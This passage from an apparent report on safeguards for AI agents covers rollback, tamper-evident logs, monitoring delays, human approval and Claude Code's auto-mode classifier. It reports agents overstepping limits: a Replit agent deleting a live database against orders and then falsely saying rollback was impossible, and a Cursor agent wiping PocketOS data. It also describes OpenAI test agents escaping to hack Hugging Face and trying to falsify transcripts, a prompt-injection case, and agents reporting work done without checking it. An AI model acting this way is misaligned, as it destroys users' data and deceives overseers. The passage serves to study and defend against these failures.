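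Many of an agent's actions take effect in systems that belong to someone else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared arrangements for voiding such actions, including a standard way to request it. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. The operator of a messaging channel between agents could similarly withdraw a malicious message before it spreads further. Two users might also agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

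The organization that would have to undo an action may not want to. An online merchant can't plan its stock if an unpredictable share of orders might be reversed, and somebody has to pay for reviewing the requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits are large enough, as US law does when it lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. They also warn of moral hazard, because if undoing actions is easy, developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents, and whoever runs the rollback bears the consequences. One answer is to treat rollback like insurance, with premiums and deductibles. Rollback can't undo physical harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, so that harm has to be prevented or compensated.

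### Deleted databases at Replit and Railway

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. Although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it worked when he tried it.

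Backups therefore existed, and the agent had not destroyed them. But according to SaaStr's own account, the application used one database for both development and real customers, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin evidently did not know from testing whether a restore would work, since he took the agent's word for it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's user guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. Replit has since separated the development and live databases, and its agent can no longer modify the live one.

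The second case began on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. In an unrelated file, it found a token that the company had created for managing web addresses but that gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

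Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as its data, so the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. The newest other copy was three months old. Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, but more than 30 hours later it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, which suggests that nobody had rehearsed this kind of loss. Railway did recover the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By then, the loss had already disrupted the rental firms, and Crane had spent a Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect cars.

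Crane and Railway disagree about part of the cause. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, the agent had far more authority than anyone at PocketOS had intended, including authority over the backups.

Neither customer had confirmed that a restore would work before needing one. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, had the same problem in February 2026, when Claude Code deleted his live database and its nightly snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it after 24 hours. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev admits that he relied on backups he had assumed would be there. He now keeps copies that the same command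 cannot delete. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He has also stopped letting agents run commands on his infrastructure, even though a mistake would now do far less damage than it did in February.

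## Logs, monitoring and response

A company can undo a mistake only after somebody notices it. In the bookshop example, the shop lost another 15 orders because the staff found the 10:50 deletion half an hour late. To find it sooner, they would need a log of what the agent was doing and someone ready to act on it.

People often use "logging" to cover four separate things: the record, the monitor that reads it, the alert the monitor sends, and the person or program that can stop the agent. In a bookshop where an agent issues refunds, the record might list every refund. A program counts the refunds each minute and texts the manager when the number looks wrong, and the manager can cut off the agent's access to the payment system.

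If any of these is missing, the refunds continue. A shop that only keeps a record finds out about them when somebody happens to read it. A monitor that sends no alerts is useful only while someone is looking at it. If the alert goes to a clerk who isn't allowed to switch off the agent, the clerk has to find the manager first.

A log alone does not prevent any of an agent's actions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes agent records that outsiders can verify, acknowledges that prevention still depends on measures such as access control, sandboxing and monitoring. If the log is accurate, a monitor can rely on it while the agent is running, and staff can use it afterward to identify which of the agent's refunds to reverse.

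### Who writes the log

In most agent software, the harness writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that only accepts new entries, but the framework itself writes it. The other thirteen had no such log.

Logs can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and doesn't log the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs looked complete but lacked calls that the model had made.

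Careful reading is a poor way to find altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 records, then asked AI models and panels of three people whether anyone had altered the records they saw. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. The human panels did worse than any of the models, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

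Logging is safer when the system that carries out an action records it in a place the agent cannot reach. At the bookshop, the payment system would log refunds and the mail server would log emails, and the agent's account would not have permission to edit either log.

### Hash chains

Even if an agent can't change its log, someone else may be able to, such as an employee who wants to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents. Changing even one character of an entry produces a different hash, which no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

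Suppose entry 57 records a refund of $150, and someone later changes it to $15. The hash of entry 57 no longer matches the copy in entry 58. Deleting or moving the entry also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls from a separate computer, includes a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. The rewritten chain would end in a different hash, so *aiAuthZ* lets a company detect the change by storing the latest hash where the attacker cannot alter it. A company can also calculate the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on short logs protected with a key, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. The attacker in these tests did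 not have the key, and an agent that could read it could forge entries.

Even an intact chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them, and they may have been false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider, another programming harness, and then made the harness write false records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28. Some actions may also never reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

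### Matching the log with other records

To find missing or invented entries in the agent's log, someone has to compare it with a record from another source, such as the payment company's statement at the bookshop. A refund that appears only on the statement was left out of the log, while one that appears only in the log never happened or has not gone through yet. Finding both faults requires checking every refund in each record against the other.

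Dai and colleagues built a general version for programming agents. A separate program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's own record. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, which allowed only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of a harmless difference in how harnesses save the last output.

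A ledger of messages can contain false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the model saw it, so the false result entered both records. The ledger of processes still held the test program's original exit code, which exposed all 11 false results. All these runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method's accuracy on a week of mixed office work is unknown.

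Some actions are recorded in one place at most. If a shop's agent reads the customer list, nothing appears on the payment company's statement, so the shop depends on its own database to log who read what. An auditor can't detect an action that bypassed every system that keeps records.

### Which permission did the agent use?

A complete list of actions doesn't show whether the agent was allowed to take them. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) uses an invented case in which a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to a claim an auditor can test, that in March a person approved a grant for each external email with an attachment before the agent sent the email. The grant is a permission from a separate authorization server that names the recipient and identifies the exact attachment.

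For one email, the agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server recorded a person approving that grant, and the mail system recorded delivering the same attachment to the same address a few seconds later, so this email followed the policy. For a second email, the agent's log contains only a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and has no matching grant, so this email alone makes the firm's claim false. For a third email, the agent's log also has no grant, but the firm has lost the authorization server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether the email was permitted.

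The click fails as evidence because it comes from the agent's own software and is not tied to a particular recipient and attachment, so the log has to record both. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent authorization requires audit records to include the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. The EU's AI Act is even less specific. It will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

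Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a model for large organizations, AAM/5C, that requires every action an agent takes alone to be authorized, continuously audited and reversible. One of its targets is that no agent acts outside the log or the authorization process. Goujon reports no measurements from using the model.

A company could test such a target before ending a pilot. The bookshop might require the agent's log, the permissions and the payment company's statement to match for 30 days in a row, restarting the count after any unexplained difference. A month of matching records would be good evidence about routine refunds, but weaker evidence about a day like the one with the damaged encyclopedias, which might not occur during the pilot.

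### How much happens before the stop

However good the log is, the agent keeps acting until somebody stops it. A simple formula estimates how much it does in the meantime:

Actions before the stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute. The monitor needs 5 minutes to detect a problem, a person needs 25 minutes to see the alert and decide what to do, and switching off the agent takes 1 minute. The agent takes 20 × 31 = 620 actions before it stops. The table shows what happens when one thing changes:

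| Change | Calculation | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × (5 + 25 + 1) | 620 |
| The monitor detects the problem in 1 minute | 20 × (1 + 25 + 1) | 540 |
| A program stops the agent as soon as it detects the problem | 20 × (5 + 0 + 1) | 120 |
| A rate limit allows 5 actions a minute | 5 × (5 + 25 + 1) | 155 |
| The alert comes at night and waits 8 hours | 20 × (5 + 480 + 1) | 9,720 |

A much faster monitor prevents only 80 actions here, because most of the delay comes from the person, while letting a program decide prevents 500. But programs raise false alarms, and an agent working around the clock at this rate takes 28,800 actions a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would send 288 alerts a day, and reviewing them at 25 minutes each would take 120 hours. People who receive that many alerts will start to ignore them. As a compromise, the program can pause the agent and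 a person can decide whether it may continue. A false alarm then delays the agent's work, and a real problem is paused without waiting for the person.

The rate has to include every copy of the agent. If the bookshop's forty workers each took 20 actions a minute, they would take 24,800 in the original 31 minutes, and a switch that stopped only one of them would make little difference. Stopping also takes longer if the command goes through the agent. Summer Yue found this when messages from her phone did not stop her agent. Cutting off the agent's credentials is more reliable, but it may leave a job half done, for example with a refund paid but no apology sent.

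The formula counts actions and doesn't measure the harm they cause. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, that would be about 5 of the 620. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for any person to respond.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to compare what the company knew with what it did:

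| 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The board was still not apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
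| July 5 | After an outage, another alert led responders to a compromised internal service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI had rebuilt the service | The evaluations resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 UTC led responders to the wider activity | They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

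In May someone noticed the behavior, but the people who could have acted on it did not learn how significant it was. On June 27 the staff had a record, a monitor, an alert and an investigation, but they decided to let the evaluation run. The exposure formula doesn't cover the June 27 case, because it assumes that whoever decides will choose to stop. After a wrong decision to continue, the agents keep going until something else attracts attention, which took eight days here.

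The July 5 response stopped the activity for a while, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations before it understood what the message board and the internet access meant. Within about a day, the agents had both again. A stop gives people time to find the cause, but they lose that benefit if they restart too soon.

After the restart, the main problem was slow detection. About eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert on July 19. Another five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the evaluation. Those hours were only 2% of the total delay, but during them agents read 956 stored secrets, took over a machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so a monitor needs the same protection from the agent as the log does.

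Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is fair for July, when OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. On June 27, however, the monitoring tool worked, and a better one would not have changed the decision that followed. OpenAI's documents differ slightly on how much it should have done. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have".

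### Hugging Face's records

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or pieced them together in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. SANS, a security training organization, notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. It recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Legitimate work shouldn't involve them, so an alert from one is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than another odd login.

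The attack also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, 7,677 of them on July 11. The agents averaged about 5 actions a minute that day, so they would have taken roughly 165 before a response that came after 31 minutes. They took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. A response within half an hour of the first break-in could have prevented most of that.

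Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the attacker by matching their records. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

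The agents had also tried to falsify their records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many wrongly believed that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating, and they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR found small falsifications in some of those it reviewed. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Even if these attempts failed, they are a strong reason to have another system record the agents' work.

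METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Nobody could have followed a record this large as it grew without an automatic monitor.

### OpenAI's production guardrails

OpenAI emphasizes that the agents ran without the guardrails it uses for customers. It had left off the filters against hacking to measure what the models could do, as the AI Security Institute did in its tests that summer. The evaluations also lacked the instructions and harness that customers' agents have, as well as "auto-review", in which a second model examines risky tool calls before they run.

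Afterward, OpenAI tested what these guardrails might have done. ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions. These monitors covered many training runs and most of OpenAI employees' use of programming agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

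These are the company's own estimates, made when it already knew what to look for. The monitoring estimate also covers only the alert, and on June 27 an alert had not been enough. Still, the tests suggest that OpenAI had useful safeguards and did not apply them where its agents were most dangerous. Measuring a model's full hacking ability required turning off the filters that block hacking, but OpenAI could have kept a monitor running, since a monitor can watch an agent and raise an alert without making the task harder. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to evaluations of its more capable models and set a deadline for pausing a run after a severe alert.

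## Human approval and automatic checks

When an action needs human approval, the agent can't take it until a person clicks "approve", so a refusal prevents harm that a monitor would only cut short. But approval is a safeguard only if that person would have refused a harmful action.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

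A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are harmless. The number of users who get rid of the prompts is more telling. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

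*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents and file systems, found that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on permissions. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button makes this mistake easy, since a tired user can create a standing rule with one click.

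### What the prompt shows

Even an alert reviewer needs to know what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, authorizes whatever code is in that file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

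They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
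| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. After statistical adjustment, the benefit of the last step could be zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Fewer prompts may not make people stricter either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. People in this group still approved 46%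 of the seven. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might want the lounge pass. But referring doubtful actions to a person doesn't ensure that the person will refuse them.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, is an automatic reviewer. A second model, the classifier, decides in the user's place whether to allow an action, although fixed rules settle many cases before the classifier is involved.

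Suppose a programmer at the bookshop asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of the shop's program code. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the product's manual, gives the order of the checks, which would produce results like these:

| Proposed action | Result | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Runs | A fixed rule |
| Edit an ordinary file in the project | Runs | A fixed rule |
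| Run a command that the programmer has put on a "deny" list | Blocked | The programmer's rule |
| Run a command that the programmer has put on an "ask" list | Waits for the programmer | The programmer's rule |
| Delete every old branch on the shared server | Blocked | The classifier |

The classifier blocks the last action because the request was vague. The programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and other people may need the ones on the server. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user can override many blocks by describing the exact action. The user cannot override some blocks, including those from the built-in rule against sending private data outside.

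The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it at more length. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

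Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This prevents the agent, or hostile text on a web page, from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. But the classifier may also lack facts it needs. For instance, if the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

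When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. These limits prevent the agent from trying variations indefinitely until one gets through. The pause also leaves the most doubtful actions to a person, who may well approve them, as the people in Yan's second group often did.

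Users can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I review". The classifier enforces the limit by rereading it from the conversation each time. If the software condenses the conversation and drops that message, the limit disappears, as Summer Yue's apparently did. A "deny" rule stays in force because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

### The test with 1,053 people

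To compare auto mode with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did programming work in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. That command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

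The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Routine human approval would have added almost nothing to the automatic check. If every command had needed approval from both a person and auto mode, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

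People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The decline among people is good evidence of approval fatigue, although they missed about five of every six dangerous commands even at the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer would. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, which means a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The 89% therefore has to be read alongside the earlier test, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

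People did much better in the other experiments. They refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, and 59.6% in Yan's study when they decided on every action. But at least a third of the requests in those studies were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to daily work. The exact refusal rate for developers on their own projects is unknown, but it would have to be several times higher than the testers' rate to approach 89%.

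### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

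These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the result for all sessions could be different. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. The figures are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence that auto mode itself prevented the harm.

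Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to defeat the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested it again, both on attacks Anthropic had seen and on attacks it had not. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

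In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. The benefit of a check was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review in Codex cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

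### Actions the classifier can't judge

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much harder, independent test of auto mode in April 2026, using 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions examined were edits to project files, which a fixed rule allows without sending them to the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often used these edits to much the same effect. Of the actions it did assess, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, and most requests are clearer than these, but a better classifier would not close the gap that the test exposed in the fixed rules.

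Other commands are dangerous because of the code they start. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another. The difference is in a file that the command reads, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell the two apart. The programmer Simon Willison raises a similar problem in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), his blog post about the August announcement. He agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking setup program.

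Wu and colleagues built a check that relies on rollback. It takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox with no internet access, and sends a report to a second model. If that model flags a problem, the check restores the snapshot. On tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this check, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers ran it with other companies' models, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The check also can't preview actions whose effects occur outside the sandbox, such as issuing a refund or sending an email.

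### Where human review helps

Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many probably just want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. But it does suggest that people read the plans. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and requires one decision, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work with a line of code. Approving a plan still can't replace later checks. A sensible plan for the auditor's report would not have mentioned the raw invoices, because the agent added them after reading the supplier's note.

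People also supervise by watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that experienced users approve actions automatically in twice as many sessions as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user message and its next stop), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent, and it argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

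The interruptions are stronger evidence of user involvement than of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. An interruption helps only if someone is watching and has time to act, which was not the case during the PocketOS deletion.

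Actions like that deletion still need approval beforehand. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It acknowledges in the engineering post on auto mode that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Users can put high-stakes commands on the "ask" list and keep auto mode for everything else, so that neither the agent nor the classifier decides whether a person sees those commands.

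Asking people to approve only irreversible actions leaves them enough time to review properly. If an agent takes 28,800 actions a day, approving every one would take about 266 hours at 33.2 seconds each, the median time with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. If only 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person could review those 230 actions in a little over two hours. But 230 is still far more than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, so the work would have to be split among several people or spread across the day.

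## Verifying that a safeguard works

Jason Lemkin and PocketOS both had backups when an agent deleted their live databases, but neither had confirmed beforehand that a restore would work. Having a safeguard is the first of four claims a company might make about it, and each claim can be true while the later ones are false. For the bookshop, the claims might be that its payment software includes a daily limit on refunds, that someone has switched the limit on, that it has blocked a refund in a test, and that it works on a busy day with real customers.

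| Claim | Evidence for it | How the refund limit could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard exists | The software's code or manual | Nobody has switched it on |
| It is switched on | The settings of the running system, with the date someone read them | A fault in the software makes the setting useless |
| It passed a test | A record of what the tester tried, on which version, and what happened | The tester sent one refund, but forty arrive at once |
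| It works in the conditions of use | Tests that resemble real use, and records from use of the current system | The system or its surroundings change and nobody notices |

The last claim usually takes an argument that combines several kinds of evidence, known as a safety case.

### Settings, drills and induced faults

To show that a safeguard is on, someone has to check the running system's settings, because a policy document may not match them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent only read data, while the agent's credential also lets it write. A safeguard can also be on in one place and off in another, as OpenAI's monitors were at the time of the Hugging Face break-in.

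A test has to deliberately create a situation that calls for the safeguard. A thousand ordinary refunds would not test the bookshop's limit, because the limit acts only when a refund would exceed it. The tester needs a copy of the system with no real money, where they could request a refund above the limit, or send forty requests at once when the budget covers only one. They could also cut off the payment company's reply after a payment has gone through, and check that the program keeps the money reserved.

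The equivalent test for backups is a restore drill. The staff delete a test database, restore it on a new machine, count the orders and time the work. They should delete it with the same permissions the agent has, to find out whether the backups survive. If PocketOS had run this drill on Railway, it would have learned that deleting a volume also deleted its backups.

People who approve actions need testing too. Hsu and colleagues recommend planting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

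### The agent's own report

Asking the agent whether everything works is much easier than testing the safeguard, but the answer comes from the same model whose mistakes the safeguard is supposed to catch. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), two Intel engineers, measured how often a programming agent finished work without checking it. They examined 45 real sessions in which one developer used the Copilot agent. The agent changed program code in 893 episodes, each running from one user message to the next. After correcting for errors in their automatic classification, they estimated that 23.4% of these episodes (95% range 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any independent check after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do list items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

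Khan and K S defined a check broadly, including compiling the program, running it, or opening the changed page in a browser. Their prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so even a failed test counts as proof. However, it can't detect checks that the developer made by hand. The rates may differ for other developers and products, but they are high enough that "done" in an agent's report should count as a claim that still needs evidence. A request for an edit isn't evidence either, because 40 of the 3,548 edits that the agent requested never succeeded, and a log that recorded only requests would have listed them as done.

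### How many clean tests are enough

Running even a well-designed test only once proves little. If a safeguard fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

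| Clean tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its tests. A claim that an agent causes damage in less than 1% of runs requires a few hundred runs without damage in each condition being compared. The true rate may be far below 1%, but the tests can't establish that.

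Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the safeguard has to act. If the bookshop's agent attempts a refund over its limit twice a year, a limit that fails 1% of the time will fail about once in fifty years. At the same failure rate, a check that has to stop 100 harmful emails a day would let about one through every day.

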